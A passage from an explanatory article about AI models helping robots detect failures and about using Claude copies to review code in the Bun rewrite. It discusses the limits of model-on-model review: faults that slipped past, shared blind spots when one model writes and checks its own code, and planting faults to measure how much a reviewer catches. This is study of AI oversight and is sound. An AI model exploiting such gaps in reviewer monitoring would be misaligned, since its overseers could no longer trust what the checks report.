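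The harder problem for a robot is detecting when it needs help. RHO's program often recorded failed lifts as successes, so it wouldn't have called a model in those cases even if it could. When a program does call a model, it should pass on what went wrong. Ready-made grasping and placing routines made AMP1's four strongest models up to 7.5 percentage points worse, which Bagherieh and colleagues attribute to the routines hiding details of their failures. A robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for the model, because a delay that is harmless on a web page could be dangerous if the robot is holding a hot pan.

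### Models that check other models' programs

Models can also read programs that are too long for people. In the Bun rewrite, two copies of Claude reviewed each change without seeing the author's reasoning, with instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed memory while another part of the program was still using it.

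Even so, Sumner lists 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. One came from a line that added a file to a list and checked the result. The line looked almost the same in both languages, but the new language's compiler removes that kind of check from the released version, and it removed the step that added the file too. Someone comparing the old and new code line by line could easily have missed this.

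Every line of the new version can be read, but Sumner's confidence in it rests mostly on the tests and the reviewers. Sumner read much but not all of the code, and checked that the reviewers were catching differences between the old and new versions. No one compared the result with a rewrite that had tests but no reviewers, so it isn't clear how many faults the reviewers prevented. Claude also both wrote and reviewed the code, which raises the problem of shared blind spots discussed earlier.

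Researchers could measure the reviewers' contribution by planting known faults in the program. If the reviewers caught 45 of 50 planted faults, that would suggest they detect about 90% of similar faults. They might catch a much smaller share of the kinds of fault that nobody thought to plant.
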